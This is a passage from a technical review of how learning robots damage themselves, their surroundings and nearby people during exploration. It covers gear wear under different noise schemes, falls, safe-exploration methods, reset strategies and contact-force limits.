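Some of the averages in the table are much more precise than others. PADA's first failure came after 339 minutes on average, with a 95% confidence interval of ±251 minutes. Even the low end of that interval, 88 minutes, is about 20 times the average for ε-greedy. Most of the intervals for the methods without PADA's restriction overlap, so those methods cannot be ranked by fatigue with any confidence.

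### Why the gentler learner fell more often

PADA reduced gear wear, but the robot fell 44% more often than with ε-greedy. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that catching a fall may require a sudden reversal, which PADA does not permit. PADA lets a joint's voltage change by at most 3.57 volts per step, so going from full power in one direction to full power in the other takes six steps, or 0.2 seconds, while an unrestricted learner can do it in one.

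PADA-2's results support this explanation. It can reverse in three steps, and it fell only 2,962 times, but with more than twice the fatigue. Its results also show that reducing wear does not always increase falls. Compared with ε-greedy, PADA-2 had a sixteenth of the fatigue and 16% fewer falls, with only a slightly lower return. Reducing wear and avoiding falls conflict among the methods that do best on one measure. The greedy learner had the fewest falls, while PADA had the least fatigue.

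OU noise produced the best walking and by far the most falls, about one every two seconds. The falls were probably due to its settings. With θ at 0.001, the noise keeps 99.9% of its value from one step to the next and takes about 33 seconds to fade. Its long-run standard deviation is about 4.8 volts, nearly half of the 10.7-volt maximum. A push that large, lasting many strides, would topple most walkers. The researchers also chose these settings for the highest return, without regard to falls. The 15,919 falls therefore reflect only one strongly correlated noise, and a milder version might cause far fewer.

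According to the study's abstract, one of its new methods, which uses time-correlated noise, beat ε-greedy on falls, fatigue and return. For ε-OU, the results support this only for falls, which dropped by about 40%. Fatigue was lower on average, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, and return was slightly lower than with ε-greedy.

The fatigue measure leaves out the impact of each step. Leo lifted its legs higher after learning with OU noise, and in five further runs its swinging leg moved at an average of 0.87 metres per second just before the heel struck, compared with 0.66 after ε-greedy. These speeds varied widely between runs. An earlier thesis by Meijdam had shown on a real motor, of the type Leo uses, that limiting changes in the command makes the motor last longer. The saving in gear wear therefore has some physical support, but the increase in falls has been found only in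 simulation.

The best method depends on what breaks first. Koryakovskiy and colleagues recommend PADA or its variants for robots like Leo, whose aluminium gears are more fragile than the rest of the body. For a robot that falls badly, they prefer the greedy method or the versions that explore in only a few steps. Hardened steel gears would ease this trade-off because they withstand re-engagements far better.

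### Noise that depends on the robot's state

PADA makes motion smoother by restricting every action, including the ones the robot needs to stay upright. Raffin and colleagues restrict only the noise. Their method, generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), replaces the fresh draw at each step with a random function of the state:

a(t) = μ(s(t)) + W z(s(t))

Here μ is the policy's output and z(s) is the list of numbers from the policy network's last layer before that output. W is a table of random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The software keeps the same W for n steps and then draws a new one. Between draws, the robot adds the same offset whenever it is in the same state, and the offset changes only as fast as z does.

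The policy's output is itself a weighted sum of the same numbers, μ(s) = V z(s), where V holds the weights that the robot has learned. The two terms therefore combine:

a(t) = (V + W) z(s(t))

For n steps, the robot follows a slightly altered policy with no noise in it at all. It may lift a leg too high or lean too far to one side, but it does so consistently. This formula describes the action before SAC squeezes it into its permitted range. The offset to each joint is a sum of independent normal draws, so it is also normal, with a standard deviation of

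√(Σ (σᵢ zᵢ)²)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the weight on zᵢ. SAC needs to know how probable each action was, and this formula provides the answer. It also allows the learner to adjust the size of the noise during training.

The number n controls the compromise. At n = 1, the method amounts to independent noise. An older form of state-dependent exploration kept W fixed for a whole attempt, which limits how much the robot can try during a long one. Raffin and colleagues tested SAC on four simulated robots, comparing several values of n with other kinds of noise. Each table cell gives the score followed by the continuity cost during training.

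| Exploration | Cheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 2,562 / 2.6 | 2,600 / 2.0 | 1,661 / 1.8 | 2,216 / 1.8 |
| Independent noise | 2,994 / 4.8 | 3,394 / 5.1 | 2,434 / 3.6 | 2,225 / 3.6 |
| OU noise | 2,692 / 2.9 | 2,849 / 2.3 | 2,200 / 2.1 | 2,089 / 2.0 |
| Noise on all policy weights | 2,834 / 2.9 | 3,294 / 2.1 | 1,685 / 2.2 | 2,294 / 1.8 |
| gSDE, new weights every 8 steps | 2,850 / 4.1 | 3,459 / 3.9 | 2,646 / 2.4 | 2,341 / 2.5 |
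| gSDE, new weights every 64 steps | 2,970 / 3.5 | 3,160 / 3.5 | 2,476 / 2.0 | 2,324 / 2.3 |
| gSDE, new weights every attempt | 2,741 / 3.1 | 3,044 / 2.6 | 2,503 / 1.8 | 2,267 / 2.2 |

gSDE with new weights every 8 steps scored about as well as independent noise and reduced the continuity cost by 15% to 33%, depending on the robot. OU noise reduced the cost further, but its scores were 6% to 16% lower than with independent noise. On the simulated Leo, however, OU noise had produced the best walking. The two studies used different learners and very different noise settings, so neither result shows how OU noise affects learning in general.

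Adding noise to all the policy's weights at the start of an attempt came closer to matching gSDE in these tests. On the ant and the walker, this method scored about as well as independent noise and had at most half its continuity cost. But it did poorly on the hopper, where it scored no better than adding no noise. gSDE's advantage is that it did reasonably well on all four robots.

Raffin and colleagues use the continuity cost as a stand-in for wear, which is reasonable but indirect. The continuity cost measures the size of the jumps, whereas the fatigue measure for Leo counts only jumps that reverse the torque. Reducing the continuity cost by a third therefore does not necessarily reduce the damage by a third.

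### The neck that ordinary noise would have broken

The most direct evidence on a physical robot comes from the tendon-driven neck of David, a humanoid at the German Aerospace Center. Raffin and colleagues first tried to train it with independent noise but had to stop early. The rapidly changing commands were damaging the tendons, which rub against their bearings, and would eventually have broken them.

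This happened despite limits on the tendon forces. The learner adjusted the pull on four tendons 30 times a second, by at most 5 newtons at a time, and the software kept each tendon's force between 10 and 40 newtons. These limits prevented extreme commands but not the rubbing, because a tendon can slide back and forth many times a second while its force stays within the permitted range.

The team then trained the neck for two hours with gSDE and for another two hours with ordinary SAC and a low-pass filter on its commands. Both learned controllers moved the head about as accurately as a controller that engineers had derived from a model of the neck.

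| Controller | Position error (mm) | Orientation error (degrees) | Jitter (degrees per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gSDE | 2.65 | 2.85 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary SAC with low-pass filter | 1.98 | 3.53 | 0.38 |
| Derived from a model | 1.32 | 2.90 | 0.16 |

The two learned controllers differed clearly only in jitter, and the filtered one had almost twice as much. The figures come from a single test movement. They show that gSDE can train a robot on which independent noise is unusable, but also that learning is unnecessary for this task when engineers have an accurate model.

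The same researchers used gSDE without a filter on two other robots. The spring-legged quadruped bert learned to walk in about eight hours of practice spread over several days, and a remote-controlled car learned to drive around a track in less than half an hour. They did not compare gSDE with independent noise on either robot.

### Filters, penalties and ready-made movements

A low-pass filter is the simplest remedy, since it needs no change to the learning algorithm, but it adds delay. The filter on David's neck removed variations faster than about two cycles a second. A filter of this type delays slower changes by at least 1/(2π × 2), or 0.08 seconds, which is more than two of the neck's control steps. A neck moving towards a fixed pose can tolerate this delay, but for a legged robot about to fall, the delay would have much the same effect as PADA's restriction on Leo. The filter's output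 also depends on earlier commands, so a learner that receives only the current state cannot predict exactly what its next command will do.

Another option is to deduct a little from the reward for every abrupt change. Raffin and colleagues did this on all three of their robots, in addition to using gSDE. Such a penalty helps the finished policy more than the beginning of training, because random warm-up actions don't depend on the reward and an untrained policy has not yet learned to avoid the penalty. Raffin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a smoothness term produced a controller that used less energy on a real robot. Exploration remained as rough as before, though, so that team had to train in simulation. A large penalty can also discourage the robot from moving at all, because standing still incurs no penalty.

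Programmers can also let the robot choose among short movements that are smooth by design, called motion primitives. The Open Ant robot had eight half-second leg movements and chose among them with SARSA(λ), a simple method that estimates the value of each available choice. Within a primitive, a hip moved at a steady rate and a knee rose and fell along half a sine wave. Lupu and colleagues found that primitives moving two legs together worked better than those moving only one.

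This arrangement lets the robot explore often without jerky motion. The Open Ant chose randomly about a quarter of the time, five times as often as the ε-greedy Leo, but each choice produced half a second of gentle motion instead of a 0.033-second jolt. But the robot cannot react until the current primitive ends, and it can only combine its eight movements. It walked at an average of 2 to 4 centimetres per second, which the researchers describe as slow yet competent.

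Rhythmic controllers build in still more. In the version that Raffin used for walking, each joint i follows a sine wave:

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

The amplitude aᵢ, the phase shift φᵢ and the centre bᵢ are fixed numbers. The angle θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and the leg swings forward, and at another while the foot is on the ground. The target therefore never jumps. The formula uses no sensor readings, so a robot under this controller alone would keep stepping in the same rhythm after tripping.

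On bert, the best results came from adding reinforcement learning to the rhythm:

| Controller on bert | Walking speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| Learned from scratch | 0.14 |
| Hand-tuned rhythm | 0.16 |
| Hand-tuned rhythm with learning | 0.19 |
| Optimised rhythm | 0.26 |
| Optimised rhythm with learning | 0.34 |

A rhythm without feedback was faster than a policy learned from scratch, and choosing a good rhythm mattered more than the learning added to it. Raffin presents this as a trade-off between generality and prior knowledge, because someone has to know in advance that the task calls for a regular gait. That knowledge would not help with a task such as opening a door.

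Rhythmic motion also shows that the continuity cost can be misleading, since two commands with the same cost can affect a gear differently. Suppose a command swings through its full range twice a second, at 20 control steps per second. Its continuity cost is about 4.8, as high as that of the simulated cheetah with independent noise. But the command changes sign only four times a second, compared with about ten times for independent noise around zero.

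### A robot built to withstand learning

Engineers can make the robot tougher instead of making the learner gentler. Lupu and colleagues did this with the Open Ant, which they published in July 2026. It weighs 1.2 kilograms, has large motors for its size and runs on mains power, so nobody has to change batteries. Its joint limits keep the legs from hitting each other or the body. The parts cost about 2,200 US dollars, excluding the plastic for the 3D-printed body. A cheaper version costs about 500 dollars.

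The researchers ran five 80-minute trials with SARSA(λ) on the standard robot and five with SAC on each version. The robot was walking within about an hour in every SARSA(λ) trial, and all the SAC trials ended with a stable gait. The researchers also shortened SAC's random warm-up from the usual 5,000 steps to 2,000, which avoided about six minutes of the roughest motion without noticeably harming the final performance.

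Even this robot broke in a number of ways during its development:

| Part | Damage | Cause, where known | Repair or redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot tips | Worn through | Repeated impacts | Flexible printed "socks" |
| Hip cover | Fractured | Stress from walking | Stronger joint between parts |
| Leg shell | Damaged | Someone overloaded it by hand | Internal ribs |
| Leg housing | Cracked | Accumulated stress | Stronger joint between parts |
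| Plastic-geared motor | Contaminated | Excess thread-locking glue and worn gears | None reported |
| Outer shell | Cracked | Not stated | Tighter screws |
| Leg | Broke off during learning | Possibly a missing screw | Repaired within 10 minutes |

Exploration did not cause all of this damage. Somebody overloaded the leg shell by hand, and excess glue got into the motor during assembly. The broken leg is the clearest case of a failure during learning, but one caption in the paper places it in a SARSA(λ) trial and another in a SAC experiment. It therefore can't show whether SAC's continuous actions or ready-made movements are harder on the robot.

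The 15 trials add up to 20 hours of learning, and that leg is the only mechanical breakage the paper reports from them. The simulated Leo, by comparison, had its first gear failure after 4.4 minutes. The difference reflects the hardware more than the algorithms, since the standard Open Ant has metal gears, a light body and motors with torque to spare.

To measure overheating, the researchers loaded the robot so heavily that its joints could not move, and commanded the motors to push down continuously for an hour. One knee motor of the cheaper version shut down after about 30 minutes, when it reached its 72°C limit. The standard version's motors kept running below their higher limit of 80°C, although their temperature spiked until the team fitted metal heat sinks. This test was harsher than walking because a stalled motor is under constant load. The cheaper version completed all five of its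 80-minute learning trials.

Wear also changes the problem the robot is trying to solve. As the Open Ant practised, its feet gradually developed holes and ground the fibreboard floor into a fine dust that altered their grip. A policy that suits the robot at the start of a long run may therefore suit it less well by the end. Lupu and colleagues see this as a reason for robots to keep learning while they work, although that would also prolong the motion that causes the wear. They caution that making more complex robots withstand random exploration could take substantially more effort.

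## Falls, collisions and states the robot cannot leave

Wear builds up over hours, whereas a fall or a collision can break a robot and damage the room in a fraction of a second. Gentler exploration does not necessarily help. The simulated Leo fell more often when it explored more gently. The severity of an accident depends on its energy and on whether the robot can carry on afterwards.

### Why learning to balance involves falling

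A legged robot topples once its weight moves outside the area between its feet, and its tilt then grows at an increasing rate. For a body that pivots over a fixed foot, a small tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 every √(h/g) seconds, where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If h is 20 centimetres, this interval is 0.14 seconds, and a tilt of 1 degree reaches 30 degrees, the angle at which Smith and colleagues ended an attempt, in about half a second. A robot that takes 20 actions a second can take ten in that time, but the last few come too late to stop the fall.

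Using those actions well requires distinguishing tilts the robot can still correct from tilts it can't. If the robot has stayed upright in every attempt so far, its data contains no examples of leans it couldn't recover from, so the value function's estimate of where recovery becomes impossible is only a guess. Falls provide those examples. The boundary also moves during training, because a better policy can recover from steeper leans.

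Some walking robots can avoid falls by moving slowly and always keeping their weight over their planted feet. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, mention researchers who chose such robots to avoid the problem of resets. Faster gaits pass through postures in which the robot would fall if it stopped moving, and a robot learning such a gait from scratch will sometimes fall.

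### The energy of one fall

The energy that a fall releases is

E = m g h

where m is the robot's mass and h is now the distance by which its centre of mass drops. Ha and colleagues' robot, the Minitaur, weighs about 7 kilograms and is 60 centimetres long. They do not give its standing height, so suppose that its centre of mass drops by 15 centimetres. The fall then releases about 10 joules, as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from a metre. Walking speed hardly matters. At 15 centimetres per second, one of the speeds the Minitaur reached, its forward motion adds less than a tenth of a joule.

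The damage depends on how abruptly the robot stops. If the body and the floor give way by a distance d, the average force is m g h / d. On a hard floor, where d is 5 millimetres, the force is about 2,000 newtons, or 30 times the robot's weight. If a foam mattress yields by 2 centimetres, the force drops to about 500 newtons. A leg or a corner of the body usually lands first, so a small part of the robot takes most of the load. Ha and colleagues warn that falls can easily damage the Minitaur's motors.

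Larger robots fall much harder. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres releases about 470 joules, 46 times as much as the Minitaur. Doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy and doubles the distance it falls, so the energy grows 16-fold while the material that absorbs it grows only eightfold. Even if a small quadruped survives a hundred falls in an afternoon, that is no evidence that a humanoid would.

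### What an arm damages while it learns to touch things

An arm bolted to a table cannot fall, but without prior knowledge it still has to learn how hard to grip a cup by dropping some cups and crushing others. To lift a cup between two fingers, it must press each finger against the cup with a force of at least mg/(2μ), where m is the mass of the cup and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a 300-gram cup and a μ of 0.5, that is about 3 newtons. With less force the cup slips, and with much more a paper cup collapses.

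The robot also presses on things that do not move. When a tabletop blocks the way, the spring-like low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards its target. Suppose the controller's stiffness at the gripper is 2,000 newtons per metre and the policy places the target 3 centimetres below the surface. The arm then pushes down with 60 newtons, roughly the weight of a 6-kilogram object, until the target changes.

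The reward often includes no penalty for such damage. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained robot arms to pick objects out of bins. An attempt earned 1 if it lifted an object and 0 if it failed, minus 0.05 for each step. A failed attempt that scattered everything in the bin therefore scored the same as a careful miss of equal length. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot rewarded only for moving a box, which will probably knock over a vase in its path. If knocking over the vase saves time, the robot will keep doing it even when fully trained.

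Repeated contact also degrades the gripper's fingers. Ibarz and colleagues found that this wear reduced one learned grasping policy's performance by 5% within as few as 800 grasps on a single robot.

### Keeping a way back open

A robot in an unrecoverable state, such as a robot helicopter that has crashed, cannot return by its own actions, so its training stops until somebody intervenes. Many exploration algorithms come with proofs that they will learn efficiently, but Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that these proofs usually assume that no such states exist. A world without them is called ergodic, which informally means that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually".

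Moldovan and Abbeel propose that a robot should explore only in ways that keep a route home open. Suppose that someone recalls the robot at a time T that it does not know in advance. Its exploration is safe at level δ if there is a return policy for which

P(the robot gets from S(T) back to s₀) ≥ δ

where s₀ is the home state and S(T) the state at the moment of recall. The probability covers both bad luck and the robot's uncertainty about how its surroundings work. A δ of exactly 1 is usually too strict, since some very unlikely sequence of events could nearly always break the machine.

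A list of forbidden states is not enough to protect the robot, because the risk of damage also depends on how often the robot visits a state. If an action has a 1% chance of causing permanent damage, a robot that takes it 100 times has only a 37% chance of avoiding damage. To keep that chance at 90% over 1,000 attempts, the risk per attempt must stay below about one in 9,500.

The condition requires a single return policy that works across all the possibilities the robot considers plausible, which is stricter than requiring that a way back exists. Suppose one of two exits leads home and the other is a trap, and the robot cannot tell which is which. A route home exists, but the robot has only an even chance of choosing it.

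Checking the condition exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter test that a computer can run in practice. Their software first finds the best return policy, with a penalty for every move whose outcome is uncertain. It then picks the most informative exploration that still passes the test. They tried this with a simulated rover on a real elevation map of a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave.

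| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the restricted rovers, those with more freedom learned more. A robot that can trap itself may therefore learn faster with some restriction than with none, although this comparison covers only one stretch of terrain.

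A later simulation shows that the robot also needs to avoid harm along the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) placed a simulated rover between a crater and a hill too steep to climb. When the rover checked only that its next position was safe, it quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. When it checked only for a way back, it could reach every position according to its model of the terrain, so the check did not rule out any of them.

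Neither method transfers directly to a walking robot. Moldovan and Abbeel's map had 5,000 squares, and their software planned for several seconds before each move. A quadruped with twelve joints has a trillion postures even if each joint is limited to ten angles, and the A1 had 0.05 seconds between actions. Computers are much faster than they were in 2012, but they still cannot search a trillion postures in that time. For most robots, the idea is more useful as a standard for judging a training set-up than as a program to run.

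### A robot on its back, a broken glass and an object out of reach

Whether a robot on its back can recover depends on its other skills. The Minitaur had a hand-designed controller that could stand it up from a variety of positions, so most falls only delayed it. Without such a controller, or with a leg broken in the fall, a robot in the same position cannot get up and the run ends. Engineers can therefore make an unrecoverable state recoverable by adding a controller, without changing how the robot explores.

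No controller can restore a broken glass, but breaking one violates the condition only if the robot's state includes the glass. If the state consists only of joint angles and the robot's own position, the robot can smash the glass, drive home and still satisfy the condition.

Including more of the world in the state creates a different problem, because some tasks are supposed to change things permanently. Ibarz and colleagues give welding, cutting food and writing with a marker as examples. A robot that always had to be able to restore its starting state could never slice a cucumber. Its programmers would have to count any state with a whole cucumber on the board as a starting state, and provide new cucumbers as the robot cut them.

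An arm that pushes an object just out of reach cannot undo the mistake, just as it cannot repair the broken glass, although a person can put the object back in seconds. The robot may not even detect that the object is gone, since Ibarz and colleagues note that it is hard to tell from a camera image whether an object has fallen out of the bin.

The condition thus does not distinguish a toy on the floor from a shattered glass. It also allows any damage that doesn't prevent the robot from returning to its starting position, such as a dented wall. Even a robot that injured someone and then returned would satisfy it. Ensuring that the robot can return prevents a run from ending early, but the designers have to decide separately what the robot must not damage.

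### When steady exploration does more harm than twitching

Time-correlated noise and similar methods protect gears by making exploration steadier. Amodei and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that steadiness can also make exploration more dangerous when a strategy follows one exploratory policy for a long time, since "a coherently chosen bad policy may be more insidious than mere random actions".

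A calculation supports them when the hazard is some distance away. The wheeled base from earlier has random speeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second. If a vase stands 10 centimetres in front of it and the software draws 20 independent speeds in a second, the base has about a 1% chance of finishing that second beyond the vase's position. If the software draws one speed and holds it, the chance is 31%. Independent noise would take 20 seconds to spread the base's position as widely as one held speed does in one second.

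Other accidents require several specific actions in a row. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A robot that chooses at random among eight movements has about one chance in 33,000 of producing a given sequence of five, but one that sticks to a single bad plan could produce that sequence on its first attempt.

The argument is much weaker when the most fragile thing is the robot itself, as with David, where rapid independent noise was damaging the neck tendons. The results from the simulated Leo don't settle whether the argument holds for falls. Steady exploration can also shorten training, which leaves less time for accidents. Amodei and colleagues' warning therefore applies most to a robot that moves among breakable objects, and least to one fixed in place with delicate joints.

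### The cost of starting again

Ibarz and colleagues describe two projects in which people reset the experiment by hand. In one, they carried a walking robot back each time it reached the end of a 5-metre workspace. In the other, they returned a hockey puck to a robot's stick. In both projects, they stopped after fewer than 1,000 attempts because their backs had begun to hurt.

A manual reset also brings a person within reach of a robot whose next movement is hard to predict. An automatic reset keeps people away but adds another forceful movement, since a fallen robot has to lift its whole weight from an awkward posture. The Minitaur took more than 12 seconds to reset, longer than an entire attempt at walking, so a robot that falls in every attempt spends most of its time resetting.

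Sometimes the reset is as difficult as the task. A robot that practises screwing a cap onto a bottle has to unscrew it before it can try again. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a self-driving car generally cannot safely undo an attempt by reversing to where it started.

### Walking in several directions to stay in one place

Even a robot that never falls needs a reset if it walks out of its training area. Ha and colleagues solved this by teaching the Minitaur to walk forwards and backwards in the same session, with a separate policy for each direction. Before every attempt, the software selected the policy that should move the robot towards the centre of the area. If the robot approached the edge and was still heading outwards, the software ended the attempt early. It did not treat this as a failure, so the learning algorithm still counted the estimated rewards from walking on.

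Simply alternating between the directions would not have worked, because the robot may learn one faster than the other and gradually drift away. The method also assumes that a half-trained policy moves the robot at least slightly in the right direction. This held in practice, as the Minitaur usually moved a centimetre or more after 10 to 20 attempts by pushing its body the right way.

Two of the three runs on flat ground, in a 5 by 2 metre area, needed no manual resets. The third needed two, both after the robot got stuck in a corner. Each run took an hour and a half and produced both gaits. In another run, the robot learned four skills, including turning left and right. An earlier system had required more than a hundred manual resets to teach the same type of robot to walk in one direction.

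Training took 5.5 hours on a foam mattress and 4.5 hours on rubber doormats, with 20 to 30 manual resets. Ha and colleagues attribute most of these resets to the smaller training areas. The mattress measured only 1.85 by 1.3 metres, so the robot had little room before it reached an edge.

The Minitaur could stand up by itself, so a run without manual resets could still include falls. Ha and colleagues counted falls only in simulation. A simulated learner that had to keep the body's tilt within limits fell about 40 times before it had a successful policy, compared with more than 100 times for the same algorithm without the limits. These figures come from five simulated runs of each version and may not match the real robot. The changes of direction cut the number of times the simulated robot left its area to 5–10% of the usual figure.

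The robot's cables tangled as it turned, so the researchers hung them from a hinged rod 2.5 metres above the floor. They also filtered out rapid changes in the motor commands to reduce wear.

### QT-Opt and the walled bin

Amodei and colleagues recommend letting a robot explore freely where even its worst action does limited harm, as when a quadcopter flies high enough to be rescued before it hits the ground. In a well-known grasping project of the 2010s, Kalashnikov and colleagues applied the same principle to seven KUKA robot arms. Each arm had a two-fingered gripper, a camera over its shoulder and a bin of objects. Over several weeks, the arms made more than 580,000 grasp attempts on about 1,000 objects. The final policy succeeded in 96% of attempts on objects that were not used in training.

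Ibarz and colleagues explain how the seven arms could work around the clock with one operator. The software generated many movements and rejected any that would take the gripper outside the space above the bin or violate the arm's geometric limits. It could also cap the arm's speed. The software had no data on the objects' positions or shapes, so these checks did not cover them, and a force sensor at the gripper stopped the arm when it hit something.

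The task made resets easy because the arm dropped the object back into the bin after each successful grasp. The drop also served as a test, since the software compared camera images to confirm that the arm had held something. In related projects, raised sides kept the objects in the bin. Each object went through an average of 580 attempts, so the objects had to withstand a lot of handling.

The arms also skipped most of the early stage. A hand-written program made the first 200,000 attempts and succeeded in 15% to 30% of them. As a rule of thumb, the researchers let a learned policy control an arm only once it succeeded at least 20% of the time. This was mainly because a very weak policy produces few successes to learn from, but it also kept untrained networks from controlling the arms. QT-Opt therefore shows that robots can practise on a large scale in a well-chosen workspace, but it is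 weaker evidence that untrained robots can explore safely, because the researchers had removed most opportunities for harm beforehand.

### Learning which objects are safe to push

A bin keeps fragile things away from the robot, but an arm that has to reach across a crowded shelf needs to find out what it can touch. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a Franka arm that held a spatula and had to cross a table of Pringles cans. The cans looked alike but behaved differently because they held different amounts of rock and packing foam. The arm could not go around them and had to push some aside without tipping any too far.

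The robot learns how risky each position is from its own measurements. After a movement of 1 centimetre, a camera measures the tilt of each can. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at untried points from measurements nearby, then estimates the risk of further positions and the uncertainty of each estimate. The software allows a position only if

m + βs ≤ q

where m is the predicted risk, s its standard deviation, q the limit and β the degree of caution. It calculates m and s for the whole range of places where the arm might end up, because pushing an unknown object has uncertain results. Positions count relative to each can, so earlier measurements remain useful after the can has moved.

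The method suits tipping because a robot can detect the tilt before the object falls, whereas a glass cracks under pressure without comparable warning. In the simulated version of the task, the arm pushed cylinders at a height of 15 centimetres above the table, where a 1-centimetre push tilts a cylinder by about 4 degrees if its base stays put. The tilt limit was 18 degrees, so the robot could detect a growing tilt over several steps and back away. A cylinder falls over when its centre of mass passes beyond its edge, at an angle whose tangent is the radius divided by the height of the centre of mass. For a uniformly filled cylinder of the simulated size, 20 centimetres tall and 5 in radius, that angle is 27 degrees. Below that angle, the cylinder drops back onto its base when the arm retreats.

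Shinde and colleagues ran 55 simulated trials of each method on 11 arrangements of objects:

| Method | Reached the far side safely | Exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Version that ignores uncertain movement | 36% | 51% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, smaller allowance for uncertainty | 82% | 4% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, larger allowance | 76% | 0% |

With the larger allowance, the arm had no violations in 55 trials but fell short of its goal more often. The true violation rate could still be about 5%. When the robot can find nowhere safe to go, the software gradually lowers β, to a minimum of 1.45. At that setting, the true risk exceeds the calculated bound about 7% of the time if the model's errors are normally distributed.

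The physical experiments are demonstrations on two arrangements of cans, one spread out and one close together. The arm crossed the table both times without exceeding the limit. The researchers compared it with a controller that headed straight for the goal and knocked cans over, which is a weak baseline because it ignores the cans. They do not report a success rate over repeated physical trials.

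The method also requires someone to choose the settings of the statistical model and estimate how unpredictable the movements are, and the cans carry printed markers so that the camera can track them. The software assumes that the arm is strong enough to move every object and that cans do not affect each other when they touch, although contact between them becomes more likely as a shelf fills up. The method learns a map of risks for a planner and does not train a policy through rewards, so it would need to be combined with a reinforcement learner before it could protect one. It also cannot guarantee the arm a way back, because the safe positions around the objects shrink or shift as the objects move, which can leave the arm with no safe move.

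## How a learning robot can hurt people nearby

A robot that can always return to its starting position may still hit someone on the way there. Early in training, the people most at risk are those running it, who have to fetch the robot, stand it up and watch over it. Engineers can estimate the force of a blow from the speed and mass of the moving part and the stiffness of the body part it hits, but they know much less about how often learning robots hurt people.

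### Who comes within reach

The person closest to the robot is usually the experimenter who resets it. Lifting a fallen robot means bending over it, with hands and face close to its legs. If the software starts the next attempt too early, the robot moves while the experimenter is holding it. Repairs carry the same risk if somebody tightens a screw without switching off the motors.

In a careful set-up, another person watches with a stop button in hand. They can stand further back, but they have to stay alert for hours. Bystanders are the least prepared because they may not know the robot is learning. In a laboratory they are mostly colleagues and visitors, but in a home they could be children.

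DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists foreseeable ways workers come into contact with a robot arm: reaching in by reflex, leaning over to watch, stepping in when something goes wrong, or picking up falling parts. An arm in the early stage of learning keeps dropping things and getting stuck, which gives people constant reasons to do all of these.

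### Blows, trapped hands and flying objects

The international standards body ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact in ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Contact is transient when the robot hits a body part that can recoil, and quasi-static when it traps the body part against something else, such as a tabletop or another part of the robot. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot manufacturer Universal Robots explains in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* that people can tolerate much more force from a bump than from a squeeze, which can cause significant damage to a trapped hand.

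A robot can trap a person's hand even when its motors are working correctly. An arm as stiff as the one in the earlier tabletop example presses on a trapped hand with 140 newtons if its target position is 7 centimetres beyond the hand. Exploration noise that is independent at each time step would soon move the target, but time-correlated noise, which protects the gears by making exploration smoother, may hold the target there and prolong the squeeze.

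A robot can also injure people beyond its reach by throwing things. If a gripper opens at height h while moving horizontally at speed v, the object lands at a distance of

v √(2h/g)

from the point of release. At 2 metres per second and a height of 1 metre, that is about 90 centimetres. Broken parts can fly off too. In October 2026, Unitree's new humanoid, the H2-X, lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a public demonstration, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

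A legged robot can also fall on someone, and its whole weight then adds to the force of the blow.

### How hard a blow is

A simple model of a blow treats the body part as a spring between two moving masses. Let m_R be the mass of the robot part, m_H the mass of the body part, v the speed at which they approach each other and k the stiffness of the body part. If both masses can move freely, they keep their shared motion after the collision, so only the energy of their relative motion compresses the spring. That energy is ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

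1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

At the moment of greatest compression x, the spring has absorbed all of it:

½ μ v² = ½ k x²

The force at that moment is F = kx. Solving the energy balance for x gives

F = v √(μk)

Suppose a 5-kilogram robot part hits a 0.6-kilogram hand at 1 metre per second. The reduced mass is 5 × 0.6 / 5.6, or about 0.54 kilograms. DGUV specifies a spring stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for devices that measure blows to the hand. With that stiffness, the peak force is about 200 newtons and the hand compresses by 2.7 millimetres.

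The mass of the hand is the least certain number here, since part of the forearm may move with it. A mass of 0.4 kilograms would give a force of 167 newtons, and 1.2 kilograms would give 269. Doubling the speed would double the force, but increasing the mass of the robot part from 5 to 50 kilograms would raise it by only about 5%, because the light hand is easily pushed away.

The collision force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact. The A1 quadruped's policy selected a new action every 50 milliseconds. A policy running at that rate could not reduce the peak in response to contact, so the robot must already be moving slowly enough to avoid injury when it touches someone.

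The model leaves out the energy that soft tissue absorbs, which would lower the force, and any push from the motors during contact, which would raise it. It also assumes that the hand can move away. If the hand is resting against a table and cannot move, the calculation uses the full 5 kilograms instead of the reduced mass, and the force rises to about 610 newtons.

### What the contact limits allow

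DGUV's force limit for hands and fingers is 140 newtons in a squeeze and 280 newtons in a brief blow. The 200-newton blow to the free hand is within the limit, but would reach it at 1.4 metres per second. The blow to the hand on the table is more than twice the 280-newton limit, which also applies to the initial peak force when a robot traps a body part.

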